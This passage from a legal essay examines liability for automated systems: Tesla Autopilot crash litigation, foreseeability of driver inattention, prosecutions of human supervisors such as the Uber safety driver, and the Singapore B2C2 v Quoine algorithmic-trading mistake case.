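Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where cyclists or pedestrians might be present. It also warned them that above 50 miles per hour the cruise control might not brake for an object only partly in the lane. Card Sound Road was plainly the wrong sort of road for Autosteer. Moore listed its sharp curves, cross traffic, cyclists, pedestrians and missing centre divider.

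Tesla relied on the manual as a warning, but the plaintiffs used it as an admission that the company knew Autopilot's limits. The manual described the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which Tesla designed it. Tesla also knew that drivers could switch on Autopilot elsewhere, because its software let them. Cummings said this was dangerous because Tesla had prepared the car's vision system to recognise barriers only on or near freeways and highways, which in her view left Autopilot effectively blind on other roads.

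Judge Bloom accepted this use of the manual but was more cautious about whether it had adequately warned McGee. He had not read it, which under Florida law normally defeats a claim over inadequate warnings. But the plaintiffs said Tesla supplied the manual only in electronic form and made it hard to find, and she held that a jury could blame the company for his failure to read it. She also did not accept the messages on the car's display as sufficient warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death.

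A precise warning can therefore hurt the company that wrote it. The more exactly Tesla described the roads where drivers should not use Autosteer, the harder it became to deny that it foresaw trouble there. But this doesn't justify writing a vague manual, which would have deprived Tesla of its best answer to the claim that it failed to warn.

The car's logs showed how McGee had used Autopilot. If a driver ignored three warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched off for the rest of the drive, which the parties called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 of them in three months. He often pulled over, put the car in park, shifted back into drive and resumed using Autopilot, after an average of two and a half minutes. He used Autopilot for 84 to 91% of his driving time and received a warning about every ten miles. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime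 away from another.

Moore used the logs to argue that the monitoring system did not keep drivers attentive, and that a week's suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that a suspension would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day. Judge Bloom found this persuasive but said that an expert does not have to be certain. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid losing Autopilot, or have kept misusing it, making a suspension on the day of the crash much more likely. She added that Tesla had since adopted a similar policy and could hardly claim to have expected no benefit from it.

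The logs are weaker evidence of what Tesla knew about McGee himself. Nobody seriously disputed that the company had recorded his misuse and had not trained him or significantly restricted him. But Judge Bloom did not find that any employee had looked at his record before the crash. If nobody had, the logs show at most constructive knowledge. She did not mention them in her reasons on punitive damages. Still, Tesla's engineers must have expected drivers to lose attention, since they built the system to count lapses, and they let a driver clear the penalty in minutes.

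Tesla had also commissioned a survey in Germany about possible confusion over Autopilot, in which 47 of 675 drivers (nearly 7%) thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs offered this to show that the name misled people and that the danger of relying on Autopilot was not obvious. Judge Bloom accepted it on both points. Tesla's best reply was that Cummings had no scientific study showing the name confused drivers, and the survey does suggest that the great majority understood.

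For foreseeability, though, 7% is a lot. A carmaker with 10,000 such cars on the road would have to expect about 700 drivers with a dangerous misunderstanding. The survey's real weaknesses are that German drivers may not think like American ones and that the judge gave no date for it. The survey could have put Tesla on notice only if the results came in before April 2019.

### A rival's design and Tesla's public statements

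By 2019 General Motors was selling Super Cruise, a system that drivers could use only on the roads GM had designed it for. The plaintiffs said GM had restricted it by location, or geofenced it, since 2016. Cummings also named Ford, although Tesla said GM was the only manufacturer able to do this in 2019. The plaintiffs used the comparison to argue that geofencing was practical and that another company had thought it necessary.

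Tesla replied that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it needed stricter safeguards than Autopilot. Judge Bloom said this affected the weight of the comparison but did not make it irrelevant. She also had evidence from Tesla's expert, who admitted that the company could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads and chose not to. The car's navigation system could already identify the type of road, and its software blocked Autosteer if the seat belt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off.

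Autopilot counted as Level 2 under an engineering society's scale, meaning that the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's main defence of the design was that, under the society's guidance, the driver alone decides when to use such a system. But Tesla had already taken some of those decisions away from drivers for safety reasons, so it needed a better explanation for leaving the one at issue to them.

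A rival's product shows what a company could do about the danger once it knew, though it is not direct evidence of what Tesla knew. A jury will judge a firm more harshly for ignoring a danger when a competitor already sells a solution.

Tesla's public statements gave a different impression from its manual. A commercial told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla staged parts of it, and one car crashed during filming. In September 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the car's radar would detect a large or dense object ahead, whatever it was, and brake. He thought this probably worked better with Autopilot on. A month later he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". Two days before the Key Largo crash he said Tesla might need to check for drivers' hands on the wheel for only another six months or so.

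There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard any of this, and he did not think Musk's claims had affected his decision to buy the car. Judge Bloom held that this was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious, because the test is what a reasonable consumer would have understood. She also accepted the statements as evidence of what ordinary buyers expected and as support for punitive damages.

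Musk's statements do not by themselves prove that Tesla knew Autopilot was dangerous, since he may have believed them. They are more damaging next to the manual, where Tesla told drivers never to depend on the car to brake. A company that encourages people to trust its product should expect them to do so, which makes their carelessness easier to foresee.

Tesla described Autopilot as "beta" software, and Moore said the company had exposed McGee to significant risk by letting him use an unfinished product. Judge Bloom excluded that opinion because Moore could not explain what Tesla meant by "beta" or why beta software would be more dangerous. Cummings could still discuss the subject, since Tesla had not challenged her on it. The ruling suggests that a label such as "beta" or "experimental" does not by itself show that the developer knew of a particular danger.

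### When earlier crashes count as notice

American courts restrict evidence of earlier accidents because it can be very persuasive. A jury that hears about a dozen deaths may want to punish the company for all of them, even if most had other causes. In federal courts in Florida, a party who wants to use earlier accidents must show that they were substantially similar to the one in the case and not too remote in time, and that their value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice or confusion.

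How similar earlier incidents must be depends on what the party wants to prove with them. If the aim is to show notice, the main question is whether the incidents are similar enough for a jury to infer that the defendant could have foreseen this type of accident. The judge therefore has to choose how broadly to describe what happened, as the courts did with the exploding lamp in *Hughes*.

The plaintiffs first wanted to use many Tesla crashes as evidence, and Judge Bloom told them to supply details of each. She admitted three in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), issued the day before the trial began. One was the Brown crash. In the second, in Kanagawa, Japan, a Tesla Model X was following a slower vehicle that moved aside to avoid an obstruction. The Tesla accelerated, and according to the plaintiffs its sensors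 failed to detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and pedestrians. In the third, a few months before Key Largo, a driver named Banner switched on Autopilot and took his hands off the wheel. About ten seconds later his Model 3, travelling at 68 miles per hour, went under a truck crossing the highway.

Tesla described the Key Largo crash narrowly, saying that none of the three other drivers had a foot on the accelerator, was reaching for a dropped object, had his hands on the wheel or had hit a vehicle parked sideways off the road. Judge Bloom used a broader description. All three had stopped paying attention while Autopilot was on, despite Tesla's monitoring. One was watching a film, one was asleep and one was distracted for an unknown reason. This tended to show that Tesla was on notice that its system did not keep drivers engaged. Tesla could still point out the differences to the jury.

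Her description is the right one for the plaintiffs' main theory, that Autopilot makes drivers complacent. The dropped phone is only how McGee became inattentive. Tesla's point about the driver's hands was better, because one of the alleged defects was that the car measured force on the wheel. In the earlier crashes, the system let drivers go too long without touching the wheel. In McGee's case, it detected his hands in the last 20 seconds but could not tell that he was looking at the floor. The three earlier crashes are therefore weaker notice that the system did not track where drivers were looking. The NTSB had identified that problem directly, but the jury could not hear that.

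The judge excluded 229 other incidents because, according to Midpage, the plaintiffs had not given enough detail for her to compare them. A long list of uninvestigated incidents may carry less weight in court than one crash with a full report. The plaintiffs later asked her to reconsider 18 accidents that Tesla had mentioned in its formal admissions, and she granted their motion in part. She refused all their requests about the Board reports, so the part she granted must have concerned other accidents.

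Tesla's own evidence had to satisfy the same rule. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 to show that no car of the time would have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour in daylight, because they had too little in common with a night-time crash into the side of a parked vehicle at more than 60 miles per hour. She admitted two later sets, which Harrington ran at night and at about the speed of the crash, with a Tahoe placed sideways in some of the tests. All the cars had their driver-assistance systems switched off, and she planned to tell the jury this.

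WSHB, a law firm that discussed the case from the defence side, considered these arguments over evidence as important as the ruling on the product claims. That is fair, because the arguments largely determined what the jury could learn about Tesla's knowledge.

### Why a Florida appeals court disagreed

The third of those crashes had already led to *Tesla v. Banner*, in which Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal rejected a claim for punitive damages in February 2025. The court found too little evidence of what Tesla knew and held that Autopilot complied with all industry and regulatory standards. It also saw no reason to punish Tesla for leaving out a technology that was not yet available and that the company had never advertised.

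Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* partly because it concerned the pleading stage. This reason is weaker than it sounds because the Florida statute requires a plaintiff to make a reasonable showing from evidence before claiming punitive damages. The appeals court therefore had some evidence to consider, not just allegations.

Her other reason was that the *Banner* record lacked the evidence she had about Tesla's knowledge, its rivals' designs and its ability to fix the problem. If that is right, the two decisions are consistent. But she wrote only that the evidence "appears" to have been missing, citing one of the plaintiffs' briefs. The NTSB recommendation and Super Cruise existed by the time of Banner's crash, so his lawyers could have used them.

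The appeals court's point about unavailable technology suggests a better way to reconcile the cases. It makes sense for automatic braking, since perhaps no car in 2019 could reliably stop for a truck crossing its path or a vehicle parked sideways in the dark. It does not fit limits on where drivers could use Autopilot, because GM was already selling a system with such limits. A company can have state-of-the-art sensors and still be reckless about where it lets people rely on them. But Banner's crash, on a highway with cross traffic, also raised the question of location, so the Florida court may simply have been more lenient about similar conduct.

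Judge Bloom was entitled to reach her own conclusion about the evidence, because a federal court hearing a claim under Florida law must follow Florida's courts on the law but not on their assessment of a different record. Her position is less certain if *Banner* established a legal rule that compliance with industry standards rules out punitive damages. She treated *Banner* as an ordinary appellate decision with no special authority.

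### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, of which about $43 million was compensatory and the rest punitive. Tesla asked Judge Bloom for judgment in its favour, a new trial or an amended award, and she refused all three in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

Before the trial, Tesla argued that Autopilot matched the state of the art and the industry guidance of 2019, and that punitive damages are generally inappropriate for conduct that meets government standards. Judge Bloom answered, on the defect claim, that compliance with industry standards is only evidence that a product is safe. Tesla's argument is stronger against punitive damages, because a company that follows common practice may be careless but is harder to call indifferent to human life. The plaintiffs reply that common practice is a poor excuse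 for a company that knew of the specific danger and had a remedy available.

The Washington Legal Foundation told the appeals court that the award violates Florida law and the constitutional right to due process, and stressed that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That finding does not decide the issue, because a jury divides fault by comparing the parties' contributions to the crash. A company can contribute less than the driver and still have consciously disregarded a danger. The insurance industry's trade association and the technology group NetChoice joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's supporting brief, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

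The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They say that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that Judge Bloom failed to apply a cap in Florida law, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The effect of a cap depends on which compensation figure the court multiplies. Three times Tesla's $43 million share is about $129 million, which would reduce the award by roughly a third. But that share is 33% of the total, which implies total compensation of about $130 million, and three times that is far more than the jury awarded.

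The Eleventh Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. It could strike out the punitive award and leave the compensation in place, because the two rest on different findings.

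## When a careless driver or safety operator stands between the system and the crash

Proof that Tesla knew drivers stopped paying attention did not settle who caused the Key Largo crash. The driver, George McGee, had taken his eyes off the road, and Tesla said that this fully explained the crash. Many cases about supervised systems involve someone like McGee, who was supposed to watch the machine and didn't. Lawyers treat this as a question of intervening cause. In Florida, as in most American states, a later person's carelessness ends the first party's liability only if that carelessness was unforeseeable.

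### What counts as foreseeable carelessness

The Florida Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Florida Power & Light Company* (2005) shows how the rule works. During a rainy Friday rush hour, a repairman opened a fuse on a utility pole and cut the power to a traffic light less than 150 feet away. His company had six trucks and seven workers in the area, but none of the workers warned anybody. Florida law required drivers to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but a line of cars drove straight through. Another driver stopped, pulled out slowly and clipped one of the cars, which slid into the path of a third vehicle. A 12-year-old passenger died.

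A lower court had ruled for the company, relying on earlier cases that treated drivers who mishandled a dead traffic light as the only legal cause of a crash. The Supreme Court rejected that automatic rule. The test was whether the harm fell "within the scope of the danger attributable to the defendant's negligent conduct", which a jury should normally decide. Only behaviour "so unusual, extraordinary or bizarre" that nobody could expect it would relieve the first negligent party of liability. This is close to Lord Pearce's approach in *Hughes*.

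A driver's behaviour can be foreseeable even when it is illegal. In an earlier case that the court relied on, a county work crew blocked a left-turn lane without putting up signs, and a confused driver turned left from the far right lane, breaking two traffic laws. The court held that the county could easily have foreseen this.

A careless party is not always liable when a later driver causes a crash. *Department of Transp. v. Anglin* (1987) contrasts two accidents. In the earlier one, a drunk driver stopped in an inner lane of an interstate highway, two cars stopped behind him, and a fourth ran into them. The drunk driver could still be liable, because he had set the chain of events in motion. In *Anglin* itself, a pickup truck stalled after driving through a pool of water on a badly drained road. A man who had already passed the truck turned round, came back and hit it. The court held that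 those responsible for the drainage were not liable for that collision.

A maker whose product needs a human supervisor has little basis for calling a lapse in supervision bizarre. Such a lapse is the most obvious way for the arrangement to fail, and lawyers would call it foreseeable misuse, meaning wrong use that the maker should expect and guard against. But the plaintiff must still prove that a defect in the product helped to cause the injury.

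### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla had a lot of evidence against McGee, much of it his own statements. He told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, that nothing had prevented him from stopping, and that he had known before the crash that it was his job to react to a stop sign. The plaintiffs did not dispute that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

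Tesla also used concessions by the plaintiffs' experts. Alan Moore agreed that drivers get distracted all the time and that people run that particular stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings agreed that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone if he had been driving without Autopilot. She knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

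These concessions helped Tesla on factual cause but not on foreseeability. If drivers get distracted all the time, a company that sells a system for drivers to supervise should expect some of them to be distracted. Tesla's public statement during the trial had the same weakness. According to Fortune, it compared the crash to many others "since cellphones were invented", and accidents that common are very predictable.

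The plaintiffs argued that McGee's inattention resulted from the design. He had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. He also accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, which Tesla argued defeated the plaintiffs' case. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida saw no contradiction between the two statements. Judge Bloom suggested that a juror might compare McGee to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but trusts the first mate to step in.

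Moore also blamed the car for a reason that did not depend on why McGee looked down. In Moore's view, if the car had braked or sounded an alarm once it detected the obstacles ahead, the car or McGee could have avoided the crash or at least reduced the speed of impact. Tesla answered that it had designed emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car of the time could have stopped in those conditions. This answers the argument about braking better than the one about the alarm, since an alarm only has to make the driver look up. But Tesla had designed the collision warning with the same limits, and argued that extending it would have produced false alerts.

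Judge Bloom refused to rule that McGee was the sole cause, because the plaintiffs had evidence that the design made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. They did not have to prove with certainty that he would otherwise have ignored his phone. She called over-reliance a foreseeable danger but did not work through the test for an intervening cause. She reasoned mostly that both McGee and Tesla had contributed substantially, which left the matter to the jury.

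The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had settled, but the jurors could still assign him a share, which reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that the split would have had a very different effect if McGee had sued over his own injuries. In most states, a driver who bears that much of the blame recovers nothing. The foreseeability of a driver's carelessness therefore helps a bystander's claim much more than the driver's own.

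A jury could find a lapse entirely predictable and still put most of the blame on the person who committed it, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault does not measure how foreseeable McGee's conduct was. But the jurors must have rejected Tesla's argument that McGee alone caused the crash, since Tesla would otherwise have owed nothing.

In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla argued that McGee's share of the fault should have been 100%, or at least much closer to it than 67%. It relied on *Kroon*, in which a federal appeals court applying Florida law held that an aeroplane's design had not caused a crash because the pilot had carried out his pre-flight check carelessly and misused the instruments. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a pilot performs a pre-flight check alone, whereas the plaintiffs said that Autopilot itself had weakened McGee's attention.

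Tesla also counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. In her earlier order, Judge Bloom wrote that McGee received only one alert in the last 66 seconds, a visual one less than two seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched itself off. If both accounts are right, nearly all the warnings came more than a minute before the crash. They show that McGee had been warned to pay attention, but they did not help once he was looking at the floor. When Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, she said that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

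### The two California verdicts of 2023

Tesla's wins in its two earlier Autopilot trials, both in California, do not establish that the company need not expect careless drivers.

Justine Hsu's Model S veered into the centre median of a Los Angeles street in 2019. She sued Tesla for negligence, fraud and breach of contract. According to *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash* (Nayak and Schneider, 2023), Tesla answered that it had told her in the manual not to use Autosteer on city streets, and that she had her hands off the wheel and failed to correct the car's course. In April 2023 the jury found that Tesla was not at fault.

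Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that Tesla knew drivers would use Autopilot on city streets, could easily have prevented it, and had chosen to allow "that foreseeable misuse to occur". Much the same argument succeeded in Florida. But a jury can accept that argument and still reject a negligence claim. The jurors may have thought that the misuse was foreseeable and that Tesla's warnings were a reasonable response, or that Hsu's own inattention caused the crash, and their verdict of no fault does not show which reason they relied on.

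The other case concerned Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a Southern California freeway in 2019, hit a tree and burst into flames. The crash killed Lee and seriously injured his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The passengers sought $400 million. *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault in first lawsuit* (Nayak, 2023) reports that their lawyers argued a manufacturing defect had made Autopilot swerve off the road, and cited an internal Tesla safety analysis from 2017. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking, that nothing showed Autopilot was on, and that only a person could have turned the wheel so far so quickly. The jury decided for Tesla in October 2023.

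That dispute was about whether Lee or the system had turned the wheel. If Lee turned it, the jury had no reason to consider whether Tesla should have expected him to become complacent. The Key Largo plaintiffs lost their own manufacturing claim but won their design and warning claims, where drivers' behaviour matters.

The plaintiffs' theory and the evidence that Autopilot was on probably explain the different results in the Lee and Key Largo cases better than the victims' innocence does. Before the Florida trial, Marquette University Law School stressed that the people hit in Key Largo were third parties, but Lee's passengers were not driving either, and the boy among them was as blameless as the Key Largo victims. Marquette also wrote that the Lee jury had "no trouble" clearing Tesla, though the jury took until its fourth day of deliberations.

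### When prosecutors charge the human

When a prosecutor considers charging the human supervisor for the same lapse, the main concern is what that person should have expected of the machine. Two prosecutions followed fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and both ended in pleas.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when the car left a freeway in Gardena, California, in December 2019. It ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. At a preliminary hearing, a police officer testified that signs at the end of the freeway told drivers to slow down. A Tesla engineer said the car had sensed a hand on the steering wheel, but that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

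Riad had the road signs and the usual warnings that Tesla gives its drivers, so prosecutors could easily argue that he should have known he had to brake. The engineer's evidence also supports the NTSB's earlier criticism of how Tesla measured attention, because the system accepted a hand on the wheel as sufficient while the car went through a red light. The criminal court did not have to decide whether Tesla should have foreseen that, because Tesla was not a defendant and there was no trial.

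The other prosecution involved a safety driver, a person employed to sit in a test vehicle and take over if the software fails. In March 2018 Rafaela Vasquez was alone in an Uber test car when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, saying she had been watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone and that the show was only playing in the background. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

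Vasquez had clearer instructions than Riad, because watching the road was her paid work and Uber prohibited its safety drivers from using phones. But Uber knew far more about the software than she did, and it was both the car's developer and its operator.

In its November 2019 report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. To reduce false alarms, it had built in a one-second delay before the software reacted to an emergency, and it relied on the safety operator to deal with whatever the software could not.

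Uber originally put two people in each car but removed one in the autumn of 2017, leaving the other to watch both the road and the system. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works.

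On those findings, Uber would struggle to argue that Vasquez's lapse was an unforeseeable intervening cause. The company had banned phones because it expected people to use them. It then removed the colleague who might have noticed, left most of the recordings unwatched and made her the only safeguard in an emergency. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work. No court ruled on any of this, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks.

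Uber was not charged. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, took over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, and in March 2019 she wrote that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She did not publish detailed reasons, and she made the decision eight months before the NTSB's report. Criminal negligence requires a much more serious failure than a civil claim does, and prosecutors may find it easier to prove one person's distraction than a series of corporate decisions by different people. Her decision is therefore no evidence that the crash was unforeseeable to Uber. It left the safety operator, who had the least control over the system, as the only person prosecuted.

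### The Katy crash

A 2026 crash in Texas raises the same issue, but the driver did much more than look away. On 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 was on a residential street in Katy, near Houston, where the road ends and traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. Within a week, her daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver, Michael Butler, for more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

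Butler told police that the car was driving itself. On 15 July the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which still requires constant human supervision. But data from the car showed that he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, had already given a similar account on social media and added that the pedal was still down after the crash.

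The NTSB called its information preliminary and said that it was still determining the probable cause of the crash, but some news reports treated its finding as conclusive. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, for example, summarised the NTSB as saying that the driver, and not the software, had caused the crash. The finding is strong evidence about who accelerated, but it does not explain why they did.

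The explanation matters, and the evidence about Butler is mixed. He told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy reported. In Texas, that charge requires proof that he was reckless, meaning he was aware of a serious risk and disregarded it. Proof that he deliberately floored the pedal would help Tesla argue that his conduct was extraordinary. If he was unconscious, he would be less to blame, and the family could argue that carmakers have always known about the danger of drivers collapsing at the wheel.

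Even then, the family would have more trouble proving factual cause than the Key Largo plaintiffs did. Both drivers pressed the accelerator, but McGee never pushed it past 20%, and his car went on steering itself while he looked for his phone, so a jury could believe that he was relying on it. A driver who floors the pedal, or slumps onto it, would probably hit the house even in a car with no driver assistance. Factual cause is therefore Tesla's best defence in Katy, and the company could win on that ground even if a jury thought Butler's behaviour foreseeable.

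The family's best reply would be that the car should have limited the acceleration. Tesla's manual for the 2019 Model S described a feature that reduced acceleration when the car detected an object immediately in its path, although it warned that the feature was not designed to prevent collisions. The feature shows that Tesla had thought about drivers pressing the accelerator when they should not. The family would still need an expert to show that a reasonable version could have made a difference at that speed without stopping drivers from accelerating when they needed to. They might also argue that using the system had led Butler to stop paying attention, but the data make that harder to connect to the crash than it was with McGee.

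The jury in the family's suit may never hear the NTSB's finding, because the federal statute that kept the Board's warning to Tesla out of the Key Largo trial applies to any suit for damages, whichever side the evidence would help. Tesla would then have to prove the override from the car's data, which the family's experts could examine and dispute.

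## Whose knowledge counts when trading programs make the contract

Trading programs can make a contract with each other without anyone on either side knowing about it at the time. If the price turns out to be absurd, a court may still have to decide whether one side knew that the other had made a mistake.

The Singapore International Commercial Court decided the leading case, which arose on a cryptocurrency exchange, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). The Singapore Court of Appeal decided the appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

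### How the trades happened

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded bitcoin, ether and other cryptocurrencies. It also traded there as a market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to deal with. Its technology chief estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. A program called the Quoter placed Quoine's orders, using prices from other exchanges.

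On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert for this failure was off. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders.

B2C2, an English trading firm, also used automated software on the exchange. The software normally calculated its price from the 20 best orders on offer. Its main author, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, realised that it could not do this if those orders ran out, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017 the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

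Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly checked whether they could repay by calculating the cost of buying the ether back from the orders available. On 19 April so few orders remained that the software treated both customers as at risk of default. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price once the cheaper offers had run out.

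B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the usual price would have been about 12 bitcoin. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges 13, but their totals are the same. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange sold some 3,000 on its behalf because the software didn't check the balance. Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the payments the next day, and B2C2 sued.

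Quoine's terms said that a filled order was "irreversible". A month before the trades, it had posted a risk statement on its website saying it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that this statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not told customers it was changing the terms. Quoine therefore mainly argued that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had bought by mistake.

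### When a mistake undoes a contract

Contract law usually holds people to what they appear to have agreed, whatever they privately believed. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. If a seller quotes a price per pound but means a price per piece, a buyer who knows the market well enough to spot the slip cannot enforce the deal. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a man noticed an online shop selling printers at an implausibly low price. He bought some and told his friends, who did the same. The shop did not have to supply the printers.

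*Algorithmic Contracts*, a Singapore commentary on the case, sets out two versions of the rule in Singapore law. At common law, the other side must actually have known of the mistake. The contract is then void, meaning it never existed. In equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed alongside the common law, constructive knowledge is enough if the other side also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until someone has it set aside. This gives a court more room to protect an innocent third party who has bought the goods in the meantime.

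Actual knowledge includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. But at common law the mistake must concern a term of the contract, not just the background to it. The appeal judges cited an English shipping dispute in which one company settled a claim after getting the date of a ship's unloading wrong. An employee of the other company noticed the error and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding.

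### The programmer's state of mind

Quoine asked the court to imagine that the two sides had met on the floor of an exchange, where nobody would have agreed to pay 250 times the market price. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting. He reasoned that someone who switches on a kitchen blender knows what it will do, but someone who switches on trading software may not, so he looked to the knowledge of the programmer who made the software work that way.

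Four of the five appeal judges agreed, in a judgment by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon. They reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. A court could therefore trace the price back to the person who set it and ask why they had chosen it.

The trial judge had looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the code, but the majority extended the relevant period to the moment of the contract. A programmer, or someone running the program, may learn of a mistake and let the program carry on to profit from it, and the majority thought it would be wrong to ignore that knowledge.

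Under the majority's test, a court considers whether the programmer meant to profit from other people's errors and realised, or ought to have realised, that the price would "only ever" attract a mistaken trader.

The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected after the trial that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind. This resembles the rule in *Hughes*, where the defendants had to foresee burns from a lamp but not the explosion that caused them.

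When the majority applied its test to Boonen, though, it described the mistake much more narrowly, saying he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", beginning with the Quoter's failure and ending with the trades. Hardly any programmer could foresee a rival's password error. On the majority's own reasoning, it should have been enough to ask whether anyone paying 250 times the market price must be making a mistake. Boonen might still have won on that question, because "only ever" is a demanding standard and he had allowed for extreme but genuine market conditions. What he believed about such prices would then be a narrower and more convincing basis for the decision.

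### The evidence about Boonen

The parties argued about why Boonen had chosen a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. His first fallback price was close to infinity. He later reduced it to about 50 bitcoin, and then to 10 in June 2016. Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, thought that Boonen wanted a price that the exchange was less likely to reject, so that somebody might pay it.

Boonen accepted that this was one of his reasons, but he gave others, and the trial judge believed his account. The old figure had applied to every pair of currencies, and B2C2 had begun trading the South African rand, which was more volatile than the dollar. Ether was new and he considered it risky. He also wanted the fallback to work as a circuit breaker if real prices moved sharply or another part of his code had a bug, and he thought 50 was too high ever to do that. He said openly that the price had to be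 good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

Quoine also relied on differences in how the software handled buying and selling. The software sent out fallback offers to sell ether, but in practice a minimum order size blocked its fallback offers to buy. It also limited how much ether B2C2 could sell, but not how much bitcoin B2C2 could receive. Boonen explained that he had wanted to limit B2C2's exposure to ether, which worried him more than bitcoin.

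The most suspicious fact was that B2C2 had changed its software on 13 April, the day the Quoter failed. Kapoor suspected that B2C2 had noticed the shortage of orders and was preparing to exploit it, but he admitted he could not be certain without full details of the change. B2C2's expert analysed the trading data and concluded that the software was placing orders no more often than before. Boonen said he had made a routine adjustment. He was trading on 15 exchanges and did not check this small market every day.

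The trial judge concluded that Boonen knew a sale at the fallback price was possible but thought it unlikely, and had not considered in any detail how it might happen. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister. The majority upheld these findings, which ruled out both actual and constructive knowledge.

That conclusion is easier to accept for actual knowledge than for constructive knowledge. A careful person choosing such a price might well have asked who would pay it, and a programmer who doesn't ask should not be better off than one who does. The majority accepted that the test for constructive knowledge is objective, but relied mostly on what Boonen himself had thought about.

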